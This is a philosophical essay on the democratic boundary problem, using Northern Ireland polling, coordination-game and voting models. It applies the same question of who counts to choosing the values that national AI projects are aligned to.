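# Inherited State Boundaries as the Answer to Who Counts, in Democracy and in National AI Projects

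## Why a democracy cannot vote on its own membership

The demos is the set of people entitled to take part in a democracy's decisions, and the boundary problem is the question of who should belong to it. Democracies normally settle disagreements by voting, but a vote cannot settle this one, because nobody can hold a vote without first deciding who can vote. David Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds that philosophers do not agree on a solution, or even on what exactly the problem is.

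Most people never face the problem of deciding who belongs to the demos, because existing state borders settle it. Norwegian citizens, for example, elect the government of Norway. Some theorists defend this practice as a principle, called the inherited-boundaries view. They hold that no principle can justify the demos, so democrats should accept the states that history has produced. A government that builds an AI system on its own citizens' values also takes these boundaries as given, although the system may affect people far outside them.

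The British lawyer Sir Ivor Jennings gave the best-known statement of the difficulty in 1956, when he wrote that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people". He was attacking the doctrine of self-determination that the American president Woodrow Wilson put forward during the First World War. Jennings granted that letting the people decide seemed reasonable on the surface, but he called the doctrine ridiculous. *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement* (Anthony Whelan, 1994) describes how the victors applied it. In Schleswig, on the frontier between Germany and Denmark, the organisers of a plebiscite split the province into smaller voting units, and the new border followed the wishes of the inhabitants. In Czechoslovakia, the peacemakers kept the territory whole, so Germans who formed the majority in many border areas became a minority in a new state.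 Where someone had drawn the line determined whether a community became a people with a right to govern itself or a minority with a few protections.

The logical trouble behind Jennings's remark is a regress:

1. Before any vote, a rule has to say who may vote.
2. If the people are to choose that rule by voting, an earlier rule has to say who may vote on it.
3. The earlier rule needs a vote of its own, and so on without end.

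### Three votes on Northern Ireland

*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) uses Northern Ireland to show that this difficulty is practical as well as logical. When Britain partitioned Ireland in 1921, six north-eastern counties stayed in the United Kingdom as Northern Ireland, and the rest of the island became what is now the Republic of Ireland. Unionists want Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, while nationalists want it to join the Republic. A referendum in Northern Ireland or across the United Kingdom could give the present arrangement democratic support, but it would not impress a nationalist, who regards the border as a kind of international gerrymandering, drawn to produce the majority inside it. Arrhenius argues that the unionist and the nationalist may both be dedicated democrats who accept majority rule but disagree about which majority should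 decide.

Recent polls give an idea of how much the choice matters. Within Northern Ireland, the union leads by a shrinking margin. *What the NI Life & Times Survey can tell us* (Hayward and Rosher, 2026) reports that in 2025 45 per cent would have voted to stay in the United Kingdom and 36 per cent for a united Ireland, compared with 55 and 22 per cent in 2017. The gap may now be smaller still. *Growing momentum towards United Ireland* (Phoblacht, 2026), an article in a paper that campaigns for unity, reports a result of 46 per cent to 42 from LucidTalk's *Belfast Telegraph NI ‘Tracker’ Poll* (2026), which used a weighted sample of about 1,050 people in late October.

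Opinion in Great Britain would decide a vote across the whole United Kingdom, since Northern Ireland has only about 3 per cent of the population. *4 in 10 Britons want Northern Ireland to remain in the UK*, an Ipsos poll from November 2026, found that 39 per cent of people in Great Britain would prefer Northern Ireland to stay, 16 per cent would prefer it to leave, and 40 per cent do not mind either way. People with no strong view would thus be the largest group in the electorate.

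A vote of the whole island would probably go the other way. The Irish Times' *Support for Irish unification growing in Northern Ireland, poll finds* (2025) reports that almost two-thirds of voters in the Republic support unity, while in the North 34 per cent support it and 48 per cent oppose it. The Republic has a little over five million inhabitants and Northern Ireland just under two million, so weighting the two results by population alone gives roughly 56 per cent for unity.

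The three electorates therefore produce three different results: a narrow lead for the union, a lead for the union with two-fifths of voters indifferent, and a majority for a united Ireland. On a ballot with only two options, the first two electorates would currently choose the union and the third would choose a united Ireland. If opinion in Northern Ireland keeps moving as it has since 2017, a vote there and a vote across the United Kingdom will also produce different outcomes.

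Under the Belfast (Good Friday) Agreement of 1998, Northern Ireland leaves the United Kingdom only if a majority of its own people want it to. But that rule drew its authority from two referendums held on the same day that year, one in Northern Ireland and one in the Republic. The negotiators had to pick those electorates beforehand, and they left out the voters of Great Britain. A bargain between governments and parties, rather than an earlier vote, therefore settled who could vote. The bargain has worked tolerably well, and Northern Protestants seem to be growing less resistant to losing under it. The share who would find a vote for unity "almost impossible to accept" fell from 32 per cent in 2022 to 20 per cent in the survey that The Irish Times published in 2025.

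Further votes might correct a badly chosen electorate. The Open University's *Nationalism, self-determination and secession* describes a proposal by Harry Beran, a writer on secession, to hold a series of referendums and to expand or contract the voting area between them until as many people as possible live in a political community of their own choosing. The course objects that this procedure favours those who want to leave over those who want to keep the existing state together, and that it may work well only where the would-be secessionists occupy continuous territory. Where the two groups live among each other, as they do in much of Northern Ireland, no line separates them, and the danger is that people move or are forced to, as happened at great cost in lives when Pakistan was created. The first referendum also needs a voting area, which somebody has to choose without a vote.

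### Constituency, domain and scope

Part of the quarrel over Northern Ireland comes from running separate questions together. Miller distinguishes three variables in any democratic boundary:

- **Constituency:** who is entitled to take part in deciding.
- **Domain:** where, and to whom, the decision applies.
- **Scope:** which issues the body may decide.

Miller's example is Oxford City Council, which can decide about rubbish collection within the city boundaries but not about health services. He sees nothing obviously undemocratic in this. The people of Oxford can govern themselves without controlling everything that happens there.

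In his ideal case the three variables match: all and only the inhabitants of an area decide, for that area, the issues that are properly theirs. When the variables do not match, any of the three can be changed, so a debate that asks only who should vote overlooks two possible remedies. If a state plans a nuclear power station close to its border, it could give the neighbours a vote, which changes the constituency. The two countries could instead merge the border districts into a single jurisdiction, which changes the domain. Or they could hand the siting of power stations to a joint commission, which takes the issue off the national agenda and so changes the scope.

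Scope matters in Northern Ireland too, where many people who disagree about which state should rule them agree that a local body should go on deciding some things. Hayward and Rosher found that 48 per cent of respondents want the Northern Ireland Assembly, the local parliament, to continue permanently, whether under London or Dublin, and that 65 per cent want it to continue for at least a transitional period.

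Philosophers who seek a principled answer have mostly focused on the constituency. They have two main candidates, and the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave both their standard form. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Under the all-subjected principle, the demos should include all adults bound by the association's collective decisions.

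The all-affected and all-subjected principles give different answers whenever a decision harms people who aren't bound by the law behind it. Arrhenius observes that Icelanders have no stake in the curriculum of the schools in Waco, Texas, but do have one in the teachers' hair spray if it destroys the ozone layer. Under the all-affected principle, they therefore have some claim to influence over the hair spray, but under the all-subjected principle they have none, because no rule made in Waco binds anyone in Iceland.

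Neither principle is generally accepted. Against the all-affected principle, Miller points out that job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody wants them on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee weigh their interests fairly, but not that it give them a vote. Miller finds the all-subjected principle more plausible, but it can only be applied once the domain and scope are settled, and in the Irish case they are in dispute. The electorate is the people of Northern Ireland if the principle is applied to British law, which binds them today, and everyone on the island if it is applied to the law of a united Ireland.

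Arrhenius is more hopeful. He treats the all-affected principle as an ideal for ranking real procedures, much as a utilitarian may judge institutions by the welfare they produce without calculating welfare before every act. Who counts as affected then depends on a theory of people's interests and on evidence about consequences, not on an earlier vote. This answers the logical regress but leaves a practical problem, because people disagree about interests and consequences, and someone has to act on one view of them. Frederick Whelan, the political scientist who named the boundary problem in 1983, held that democratic theory cannot solve it.

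### Whose values an AI system serves

AI developers face a version of the same question. Researchers usually describe alignment as making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that this description does not specify which values or whose. The missing part is the alignment target, meaning the people, values or instructions that developers train a system to serve.

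*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adopts the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between five possible targets for alignment: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Suppose a man instructs an AI assistant to find him the fastest loan available. He intends to use it to pay the rent on Friday. He would prefer not to read the terms, he has an interest in avoiding a debt he cannot repay, and he may value not having to ask his brother for help. An assistant that served his instructions would fill in the form, while one that served his interests might argue with him.

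All five belong to one man, so choosing between them raises no question of membership, but that question arises as soon as a second person is involved. A model that answers millions of users on abortion, inheritance or land ownership cannot match the values of all of them, so its developers have to decide whose values count and how to combine them. Even a system that only follows instructions needs a list of the people who may give them and a rule for handling conflicting orders.

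An AI constitution is a written list of principles that developers use in training to score or correct a model's answers. In a typical version, a model drafts an answer, checks it against one of the principles and rewrites it, or a model uses a principle to pick the better of two answers, and the developers train on the results. The procedure works the same way whatever the principles are, and *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) stresses that such techniques put norms into a system but do not determine what the norms should be. A few employees or a panel of experts could write the principles, or the public could decide them by vote. A public vote needs an electorate, so Jennings's remark applies to it. Experts also need a list of who counts, even if they consult nobody, because they have to know whose good they are writing for.

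In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a future superintelligence should aim at humanity's extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) explains that this is attractive because people's current wishes may be confused, ignorant or self-destructive, and an AI that simply carried them out would carry out the mistakes too. It would also largely avoid the problem of deciding who counts if everyone's improved wishes converged, since it would then hardly matter whose wishes the AI started from. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that they would converge, because the proposal suggests that humanity's many moral disagreements all come from things like misunderstanding or too little time to think. If some disagreements survive reflection,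 the result depends on whose wishes were included.

The same dependence appears in less ambitious proposals. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes that AI follow "the values we aspire to rather than the preferences we reveal", which depends heavily on who "we" are. Developers also cannot avoid the choice by telling the AI to work out who would count on reflection, because the answer depends on whose reflection it consults, which is the second step of the regress again.

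A national AI project is an AI system that a state or firms acting for it build or sponsor to serve that state's population. Its designers already have a list of whom to consult, since they can survey the citizens, or ask the citizens' government, and train on the answers. In Miller's terms, they take the constituency from the state, whether or not the system's domain ends at the same border. Is this justified, when states acquired their members through history and without a vote?

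## The view that existing states settle who the people are

A theorist who writes that history settles who the people are may be describing how states came about, giving up on finding a better answer, or recommending that people keep the borders they have. Only the recommendation would justify a government's reliance on its own list of citizens. Four well-known writers come close to the inherited-boundaries view, but they mostly describe how states came about or give up on finding a better answer.

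### What Schumpeter, Dahl, Whelan and Habermas claimed

The economist Joseph Schumpeter asked in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), "Must we not leave it to every populus [people] to define himself?" He was discussing who inside a country may vote, not where its borders should run, and his example was the voting age. Every democracy bars children from voting because it considers them unfit. But fitness is a matter of opinion and degree, and a country may judge it by income, religion, sex or race. Schumpeter argued that observers who dislike such a rule should criticise the beliefs behind it rather than call the country undemocratic.

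His claim is about what the word "democracy" means. He regarded democracy as a method for reaching decisions, whether good or bad, and he asked his readers to imagine a country that persecuted Christians, burned witches and slaughtered Jews by democratic procedure. He could therefore leave a people to define itself without approving of what it chose. But his answer does not stop the regress. He wrote that what matters is that "the society in question admits" the reasons for an exclusion. If a country bars half its adults from voting and they object, we can say that the society admits those reasons only if we assume that the barred half does not belong to it.

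Robert Dahl wrote in a 1970 book that "the nation-state is what history has made it." Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (2021), point out that he was explaining why other theorists had ignored the boundary problem, which they did because they took it for granted that a people had already constituted itself. Dahl was sceptical of that assumption, though out of context his remark can sound like advice to leave borders alone. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018), finds the same habit in the Danish jurist Alf Ross, who measured how democratic a country is partly by the share of the people who may vote, without saying who the people are.

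By 1989 Dahl had split the question in two. The problem of inclusion is who within a political unit may vote, and he answered it with the all-subjected principle. The problem of the unit is which units should exist, and he was resigned about this one, writing that democratic ideas "do not yield a definitive answer".

Frederick Whelan was even more resigned, holding that democratic theory cannot settle boundary disputes at all. He added that democracy is workable only when people find "a historically given solution" acceptable. He meant this as a condition for democracy and did not tell people to accept their inherited border where many reject it, as in Northern Ireland. He hoped that admitting the difficulty would moderate the excessive claims people make for democracy.

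The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote in *The European Nation-State*, an essay from the 1990s, that who gets the power to define a political community's boundaries depends on "historical chance and the actual course of events", normally wars and civil wars. He thought that looking for a better answer in a right to national self-determination, the doctrine Jennings had ridiculed, was a mistake with grave practical consequences. But he also didn't think that history gives borders any authority. He warned that nationalists invoke an "organic" nation to hide how arbitrary borders are, and so lend them an "aura of imitated substance".

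Habermas makes a recommendation only in a companion essay, where he sees "no compelling normative reason to secede" as long as all citizens have equal rights and nobody suffers discrimination. If the central state violates the rights of people who live together in one territory, they may secede. He is cautious about secession because new nation-states have mostly arisen at the expense of weaker peoples, and persecuted groups have often become persecutors once they had their own state. In this account, the case for keeping a border depends on how the state treats its citizens now, however old the border is.

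More recent writers attach similar conditions. The political theorist Rainer Bauböck ties democracy closely to territorial jurisdictions, but Pellegrino notes that he does not mean this as a conservative defence of existing borders. People may still contest a particular boundary, for example if it denies some of them full membership in a self-governing polity.

### From arbitrary borders to keeping them

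The unconditional recommendation is easiest to find in the writing of a critic. Miller describes a conservative response to the boundary problem, on which democrats should stay with existing nation-states because any change merely replaces one form of arbitrariness with another. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Only a vote or a democratic principle could justify a demos.
2. No vote can do so, because an earlier rule has to say who may take part in it.
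3. No principle can do so, because every candidate fails.
4. So every boundary is arbitrary.
5. Existing states already provide nearly everyone with a demos.
6. So democrats should keep the boundaries of existing states.

Critics reject the first and third premises, but even if both are true, the conclusion does not follow. If every boundary is arbitrary, the old border is as arbitrary as any new one, and a person who has no reason to prefer either should be indifferent between them. The philosopher Robert Goodin, whom Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson quote, observed that if democratic theory does not cover membership, nobody can violate it "by organizing the demos in any manner that we choose". Other theorists, in Miller's account, conclude that outsiders may challenge the demos at any time. Line 4 gives equal support to keeping the borders, drawing them at will and contesting them forever.

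A border can also be "arbitrary" in two senses. It can be arbitrary in its origin, for example because it lies where two armies happened to stop, or in its merits, meaning that no other line would be better or worse for the people who live with it. Habermas's remarks about war support only the claim about origins. The conservative argument depends on the claim about merits, because otherwise a change might replace a bad border with a good one.

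The argument lacks a premise about the losses from moving a border, and a small game shows how that premise works. Two neighbouring districts, East and West, must each decide whether to treat the existing line or a new one as the border between them. The line determines which courts people obey and where they pay their taxes. If both districts follow the same line, each gets an orderly life, worth 10. If they follow different lines, two sets of officials claim the same villages and both districts get nothing. The new line may suit people better, by an amount G for each district, but each district loses C by moving to it, through spending on new registers, schools and courts, lost trade and perhaps fighting. Each cell of the table gives East's payoff first and West's second.

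| | West follows the old border | West follows the new border |
|---|---|---|
| **East follows the old border** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **East follows the new border** | 0, 0 | 10 + G − C, 10 + G − C |

If 10 + G − C is above zero, both ways of agreeing are stable, because neither district gains by switching alone. The old border is better whenever G, the gain from moving, is smaller than C, what each district loses by moving. If G is 2 and C is 3, each district ends up with 9 by moving instead of 10 by staying. If G is 5 and C is still 3, each ends up with 12 by moving, so they should move. If the two lines are equally good, G is zero and any loss from moving is a reason to stay.

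The repaired argument is that people should keep an arbitrary border because they have already organised their lives around it, and changing it would burden them without benefiting them. The past matters only because it explains their present situation. David Hume gave long possession a similar role in settling who should rule.

Miller objects to the conservative conclusion, however, arguing that people have redrawn borders in ways that benefited democracy, typically where the old border enclosed populations who found it hard to live together as one people. In the terms of the game, G was larger than C in those cases. In August 1905, for example, Norwegian voters approved the end of the union with Sweden by 368,208 votes to 184. Women could not vote, but some 244,000 of them signed petitions in support. Sweden chose not to fight, which kept C low, and both countries have been stable democracies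 for most of the time since.

A conservative may reply that successes are easy to pick out in hindsight, and that each successful change encourages claims elsewhere. Miller himself accepts that constant dispute over every boundary would harm democracy, which needs a fairly stable demos to make coherent decisions over time. C should therefore include the unsettling effect on other borders. This makes changes harder to justify, but some will still be justified. The conservative case also weakens over time, because most of C is incurred once, while the gain from a better border recurs every year. An annual gain of only half a unit offsets a C of 3 in six years.

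Unequal payoffs create another problem. Suppose the old border gives East 10 but West minus 1, because East outvotes West on everything that matters. West now does better by refusing to recognise the border, which gives it 0, and the border no longer coordinates anyone. Whelan's condition applies here too, since an inherited solution works only among people who find it acceptable. The rule also rewards threats, because C includes the resistance expected from people who benefit from the old border. A government that promises to fight any change raises C and so strengthens its own case for keeping the territory.

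A deeper problem for the inherited-boundaries view is that comparing G with C requires telling better borders from worse ones. If people can do that, boundaries are not all arbitrary in their merits, and line 4 is false. If nobody can, G is always zero and the rule protects every existing border, however badly people fare behind it. Defenders who want to avoid that result need a standard for judging boundaries, such as political equality and solidarity. Miller and the political theorist Sarah Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, largely defend existing states on those grounds.

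### Exclusion inside the border

Dahl thought that Schumpeter's position, that every people may define itself, led to absurdities. The American South excluded its black population from the demos, and Dahl argued that it was to that extent "undemocratic in relation to its black population". By Schumpeter's standard, he argued, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. He also imagined a Soviet Politburo, the small committee at the head of the Communist Party, that ruled the party but made its own decisions democratically, and whose members could therefore count as a people by the same standard.

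Schumpeter had already accepted something very close to this. He wrote in a footnote that rule by the Bolshevik party would not by itself entitle anyone to call the Soviet Republic undemocratic. They could call it that only if the party ran its own affairs undemocratically, which he thought it obviously did. He also listed the South among his examples of exclusion by race. A follower of his can therefore accept all of Dahl's examples and reply that "democratic" is not a term of praise.

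Nili (2017) argues in *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* that this dispute is somewhat beside the point, because basic morality rules out racist exclusion whether or not a racist regime counts as democratic. That seems right about the American South. The moral argument helps less in Northern Ireland, where a vote in the North alone and a vote of the whole island are both morally respectable.

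Dahl's objection is also weaker against inherited borders than against Schumpeter. Nobody doubted that black southerners lived in the United States and under its laws. A democrat can therefore take the border from history and apply the all-subjected principle to everyone inside it. In Miller's terms, history fixes the domain and a principle fixes the constituency. This version of the inherited-boundaries view is more defensible than one that also takes the electoral roll from history, and it fits both Dahl's later position and Habermas's demand for equal rights.

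A government might try to exclude people by moving the border. In 1976 South Africa declared the Transkei, one of the "homelands" it had set aside for black people, an independent country. It then withdrew South African citizenship from the people it assigned there, many of whom lived and worked elsewhere in South Africa. A defender of inherited boundaries can point out that this international border was new and that almost no one outside South Africa accepted it.

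### A nuclear test near the Mexican border

Arrhenius argues that much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish a normative ideal from a decision method. A normative ideal is a goal, such as a just society or a fair distribution of influence. A decision method is a practical strategy for getting closer to that goal. An ideal has to hold in every case it covers, while a method that works in most cases can still be useful.

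Arrhenius thinks the rule of taking existing states as given is a poor ideal. It offers no guidance when the border itself is in dispute, which is when people most need it. It also covers only states, although people can organise families, firms and the world community democratically too. And it takes no account of whom a decision affects. He supposes that the United States government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and expects the fallout to kill and injure several people. It can hold the test over the Nevada desert, where only Americans would suffer, or near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout only to Mexicans. The government holds a referendum, and a large majority of Americans votes for the Mexican border. If existing states settle who counts, this decision is democratically impeccable, and even better than a test in Nevada, because the wishes of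 Mexicans should have no effect on an American decision.

The example is strong, but it does not show that Mexicans should have had a vote. The United States has about 340 million inhabitants and Mexico about 130 million, so if everyone in a joint referendum voted to keep the fallout away from home, the Americans would win. Miller points out that, in general, adding a minority to an electorate may not change the outcome. Arrhenius could answer that people should have influence in proportion to their stake. He writes that the people of Mururoa, an atoll in the Pacific, should have had much more influence over the decision to hold the French tests there, which affected their surroundings so deeply. But weights heavy enough to protect the Mexicans would amount to a veto, and a treaty that forbids states to drop fallout on their neighbours would protect them more simply. It would limit what Americans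 may decide without changing who votes.

So a defender of inherited boundaries can answer the nuclear test by conceding that a state has duties to people outside its demos, but can no longer claim that a decision is beyond reproach because the right citizens made it.

The distinction between ideal and method also answers Whelan. If democracy is only a decision method, it doesn't need to be able to choose its own electorate, because whatever ideal justifies using democracy can also determine who belongs to the electorate. Inherited borders may likewise serve well as a rule of thumb, provided that some ideal explains why they usually work and when to set them aside. The coordination game is a rule of thumb of this kind.

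### Whether the problem is insoluble

The conservative argument starts from despair about finding a principle, and several philosophers think the despair premature. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson separate three problems that often go under one name:

- **Procedural:** a decision is democratic only if an earlier democratic decision fixed who could take part in it.
- **Conceptual:** the concept of democracy does not determine who belongs to the demos.
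- **Value-focused:** the reasons for wanting democracy do not determine it either.

They think that the procedural requirement is false. Suppose a king about to lose his throne decrees that all his subjects may debate and vote on equal terms. His subjects never voted on that rule and would have rejected it. They then debate some question fully and decide it unanimously. Their decision is surely democratic even though a king made the rules, just as a king's decree is still monarchical even if the people once voted to have a monarchy. Every electorate on earth also has an undemocratic decision somewhere in its past, so the requirement would imply that nobody has ever made a democratic decision.

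This removes premise 1 of the conservative argument, which both helps and hurts the inherited-boundaries view. It helps because votes held inside an undemocratic border can still be democratic. Norwegian elections are democratic even if no vote ever settled who the Norwegians are. It hurts because the regress was the main reason to think that democrats had no better basis than history for deciding who the people are. The value-focused problem then has answers, though Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson accept that theorists will draw the demos differently depending on what they think makes democracy desirable. That is ordinary moral disagreement, but it can still leave two sides without an electorate they both accept.

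In *The Demos and Its Critics* (2019), Aaron Maltais, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Ludvig Beckman argue that if no demos can be more legitimate than another, a critic has no grounds for objecting to any of them, including the old electorate of the American South. Their argument is aimed at the many theorists who call the problem insoluble and believe that this gives them critical distance from the way states now define their members. Maltais and his colleagues also argue that nobody can endorse democracy without accepting some standards for a legitimate demos that do not depend on a vote. For instance, someone who supports democracy because people deserve an equal say already has a reason to object when a state denies some of its subjects any say.

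### A decision by tomorrow morning

Political realists defend the existing demos on different grounds. They hold that legitimacy depends on what politics requires in a particular time and place, not on moral principles that come before politics. Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, for whom the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A legitimate state has to answer it in a way that makes sense to the people under its power. Rodin argues that a state must also be able to take a democratic decision "tomorrow morning" without debating "the evening before" who should take it, and that nobody should be able to undo the decision afterwards by reopening that question. Only a bounded demos makes this feasible, and in his view the citizens are that demos.

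Rodin's opponent is the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, who argues that a state owes a democratic say to everyone it coerces, including foreigners it keeps out at the border. Rodin replies that no state could give a vote to everyone with a grievance about coercion. He treats these people's claims as claims of justice instead. A state can have moral duties towards foreigners and still be legitimate without their votes.

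The deadline is a real constraint. Leaving the electorate open does the most harm just before a decision, which gives inherited borders some of the support that C gave them in the game. Rodin's argument is weaker when he moves from a bounded demos to one made up of citizens. He takes a subject of the state to be a citizen, but Williams defined a subject more broadly, as "anyone who is in its power" and whom it thinks it may rightfully coerce. That includes foreign residents, who pay taxes and can be imprisoned like everyone else.

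Rodin's use of ancient Sparta shows the difficulty. The Spartans openly treated the helots, whom they held in bondage, as enemies, and Williams remarked that nothing could be said to the helots to explain why they should not revolt. Rodin takes the case to show that a state can coerce a group without justifying itself to them and still be legitimate in relation to the people whose acceptance it seeks. But then a state can escape the duty to justify itself to people by refusing them citizenship. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that might does not make right, which Williams and Rodin both insist on.

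The deadline is also no reason to prefer a list of citizens to any other list that is ready in time. Parliament can add foreign residents to the electoral roll this year and use the new roll in an election next year, so membership is settled well before the vote. New Zealand has let permanent residents vote in national elections since 1975, and it still forms governments and passes budgets.

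## Democratic reasons for keeping boundaries with accidental origins

Song and Miller accept that a border's position is largely an accident. They defend roughly the borders that exist now because, they argue, the people inside them can govern themselves as equals, which an electorate assembled afresh for each decision could not do. Song says she does not favour the status quo for its own sake. This defence depends on what a border makes possible today, so it can succeed for some borders and fail for others.

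### Song's argument for the state

Song thinks Whelan's pessimism about democratic theory is justified only if democracy is nothing more than a procedure. If people value the procedure because it treats them as equals, equality can also guide the choice of members.

Song calls political equality a constitutive condition of democracy, meaning that it is part of what democracy is. Political equality requires equal rights, such as the right to vote and freedom of speech. Because Song holds a deliberative view of democracy, on which citizens exchange reasons before they vote, she also includes freedom of religion, even where it has no bearing on political participation. People also need a real chance to use their rights. A cleaner with two jobs has the same vote as a lobbyist, but she has less money, knows less about the tax bill before parliament and has less time to try to influence it.

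Solidarity, by contrast, is an instrumental condition, meaning that democracy works badly without it even though it is not part of democracy's definition. Song uses the term to mean that people give some weight to each other's interests for the other person's sake. Someone who gives up a strongly held position today has to trust that others will do the same later. Well-off citizens also have little selfish reason to pay for food stamps or housing subsidies, and without such help poorer citizens have less chance of influencing politics.

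Song then argues that the all-affected and all-subjected principles would undermine both conditions. Each decision affects or coerces different people, so each would need a new electorate, and she expects people would spend most of their energy arguing about who should have a say. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, adds an enforcement problem. Neighbours in different electorates would live under different laws, and people could not easily tell which rights and duties they shared with those they dealt with. A single electorate of all humanity would avoid this, but Song thinks it would be too large for equal influence or mutual concern.

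Song's evidence about size is mixed. Turnout is highest in small countries such as Malta, but the research she cites finds that the main difference is between very small countries and all the rest, so it gives little idea of whether a world electorate would have lower turnout than India's. She also discusses a 2006 study by the economist Andrew Rose, in which larger countries scored higher on Polity IV, a widely used index of democracy. Song replies that the index largely ignores who may vote, since it rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, although Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. That is a good reason to distrust the index, but it doesn't show that size harms democracy.

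Song therefore gives three reasons for bounding the demos by the state. First, the state secures the rights that democracy consists of, because it has courts to settle disputes about them and the power to enforce the rulings. She calls this role "historically contingent but morally relevant". Second, the state's lasting institutions give citizens reason to trust one another and take part. Third, because the state's territory is fixed, representatives know in advance whom they must answer to.

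These are good reasons to have states, but they rarely favour one state over another. The United Kingdom and the Republic of Ireland both have independent courts and elected representatives with fixed constituencies, so either could secure the rights of people in Northern Ireland. Solidarity is the only reason that might favour one of them, and the two communities there feel it towards different states. To defend a particular boundary, Song would also have to point to the harm of moving it, or show that the people inside it do better together than they would in other combinations. Her reasons also support defining the people by territory rather than by citizenship. She supports votes for resident foreigners, as long as this is compatible with political equality for existing citizens.

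### Winning more often than not

In a single vote, the majority usually gets its way at the minority's expense, so the two do not have equal influence. But Miller argues that if membership is stable, so that the same people make many decisions together, each of them can expect to be influential "more often than not".

A simple model tests this. Suppose that n people vote yes or no, where n is odd, and that each is equally likely to favour either side, independently of everyone else and of earlier votes. Consider one voter, Anna. If the other n − 1 voters split evenly, her vote breaks the tie and she wins. If they do not, she is as likely to agree with their majority as to disagree. Her chance of winning is therefore one half plus half the chance of a tie among the others:

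P(win) = 1/2 + C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people out of a. With three voters, the other two disagree half the time, so Anna wins with probability 0.75. Her probability of winning is about 0.69 with five voters and about 0.54 with 101. With a million it is about 0.5004, so she would win in roughly 5,004 out of 10,000 votes.

In this model, Miller's claim is thus true only of being on the winning side, and only just true for an electorate the size of a country. A large, stable demos gives Anna a fair share of the victories but almost no individual influence, which Miller defines as the capacity to shift an outcome. Her vote does that only when the others tie, which happens half the time among three voters, 8 per cent of the time among 101 and less than 0.1 per cent of the time among a million.

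Even the fair share disappears if people vote in fixed blocs. The table compares three large electorates, each split into groups of 60 and 40 per cent, and shows how often a member of each group wins a vote.

| How people vote | Larger group | Smaller group | Average citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently on every issue | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| In blocs on half the issues | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
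| In blocs on every issue | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The average citizen wins most often in the most divided society, because every decision there pleases 60 per cent of the people. But it is always the same 60 per cent, so the other 40 per cent always lose. Stable membership makes this worse, because if the electorate changed from one decision to the next, the losers would change too.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano calls the smaller group in such a society a persistent minority, which he defines in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) as a group of significant size that "never or almost never gets its way" in votes. He argues that its members in effect have no means of affecting the law, which undercuts the authority of the democratic assembly. Northern Ireland came close to this for half a century. The Ulster Unionist Party won every election to the Northern Irish parliament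 between 1921 and 1969, and historians usually credit the Nationalist members with only one law, the Wild Birds Protection Act of 1931.

### Living in a common world

Miller's remedy is to draw borders around people whose interests overlap. He borrows the idea of a "common world" from Christiano's *A democratic theory of territory and some puzzles about global democracy* (2006), meaning a society in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. People then have roughly equal stakes in how the society develops, and Christiano argues that equal votes are a just way for people with equal stakes to make decisions.

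Christiano thinks that many states are now common worlds, because so much of their inhabitants' lives depends on the same laws, courts and schools. States often caused this by drawing everyone into those institutions. The definition fits states only loosely, and he guesses that in many countries it covers 80 to 90 per cent of the population. Song doubts even this loose fit, because people's fundamental interests are increasingly intertwined across borders. Christiano accepts that people in different states affect each other, but thinks they usually do so too little to form a common world.

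A more serious difficulty for Miller's purpose is that connected interests can still conflict. Two communities that share a police force and a school system both have a great deal at stake in them, but if they want opposite things, the larger community wins every time. Christiano says interests may be interdependent merely because people's actions impinge on one another, so a common world can contain a persistent minority. A common world explains why everyone should have an equal vote, but it doesn't keep majorities from becoming permanent. Preventing that requires divisions that cut across each other, so that a Catholic farmer votes with Protestant farmers on milk prices and with Catholic teachers on schools.

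Christiano also holds that a community's arbitrary origins are not a basic problem for democracy. Holder (2011), in *Democratic Authority From the Outside Looking In*, objects that a tie made by force is wrongful, which is worse than arbitrary. Her main example is Canada, where governments legally restricted who belonged to indigenous communities and removed children from their families, deliberately weakening those communities' power to decide for themselves. Christiano concedes that grave injustice at the founding sometimes makes it problematic to treat the people involved as one community of equals. For persistent minorities, he proposes partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation.

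### When equality requires a new border

Miller accepts that his argument can count against an existing border. He thinks a border deserves support because of the people it now encloses, who must be "capable of living together as political equals". He sees an egalitarian case for creating new units where a majority settles every cultural question its own way. Song agrees that persistent minorities and past injustice can be good reasons to change a boundary. The reasoning that supports keeping Norway's border therefore also gave nationalists in Northern Ireland a case for changing theirs.

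A new border can reduce the number of people in a persistent minority, but seldom to zero. According to the 1911 census, about 1.15 million of Ireland's 4.4 million people were not Catholic. If we treat religion as a rough guide to politics and assume that each side always voted together, all 1.15 million would have been in a persistent minority in a single self-governing Ireland. Partition instead left about 760,000 people in the minority, about 430,000 Catholics in the north and 330,000 non-Catholics in the south.

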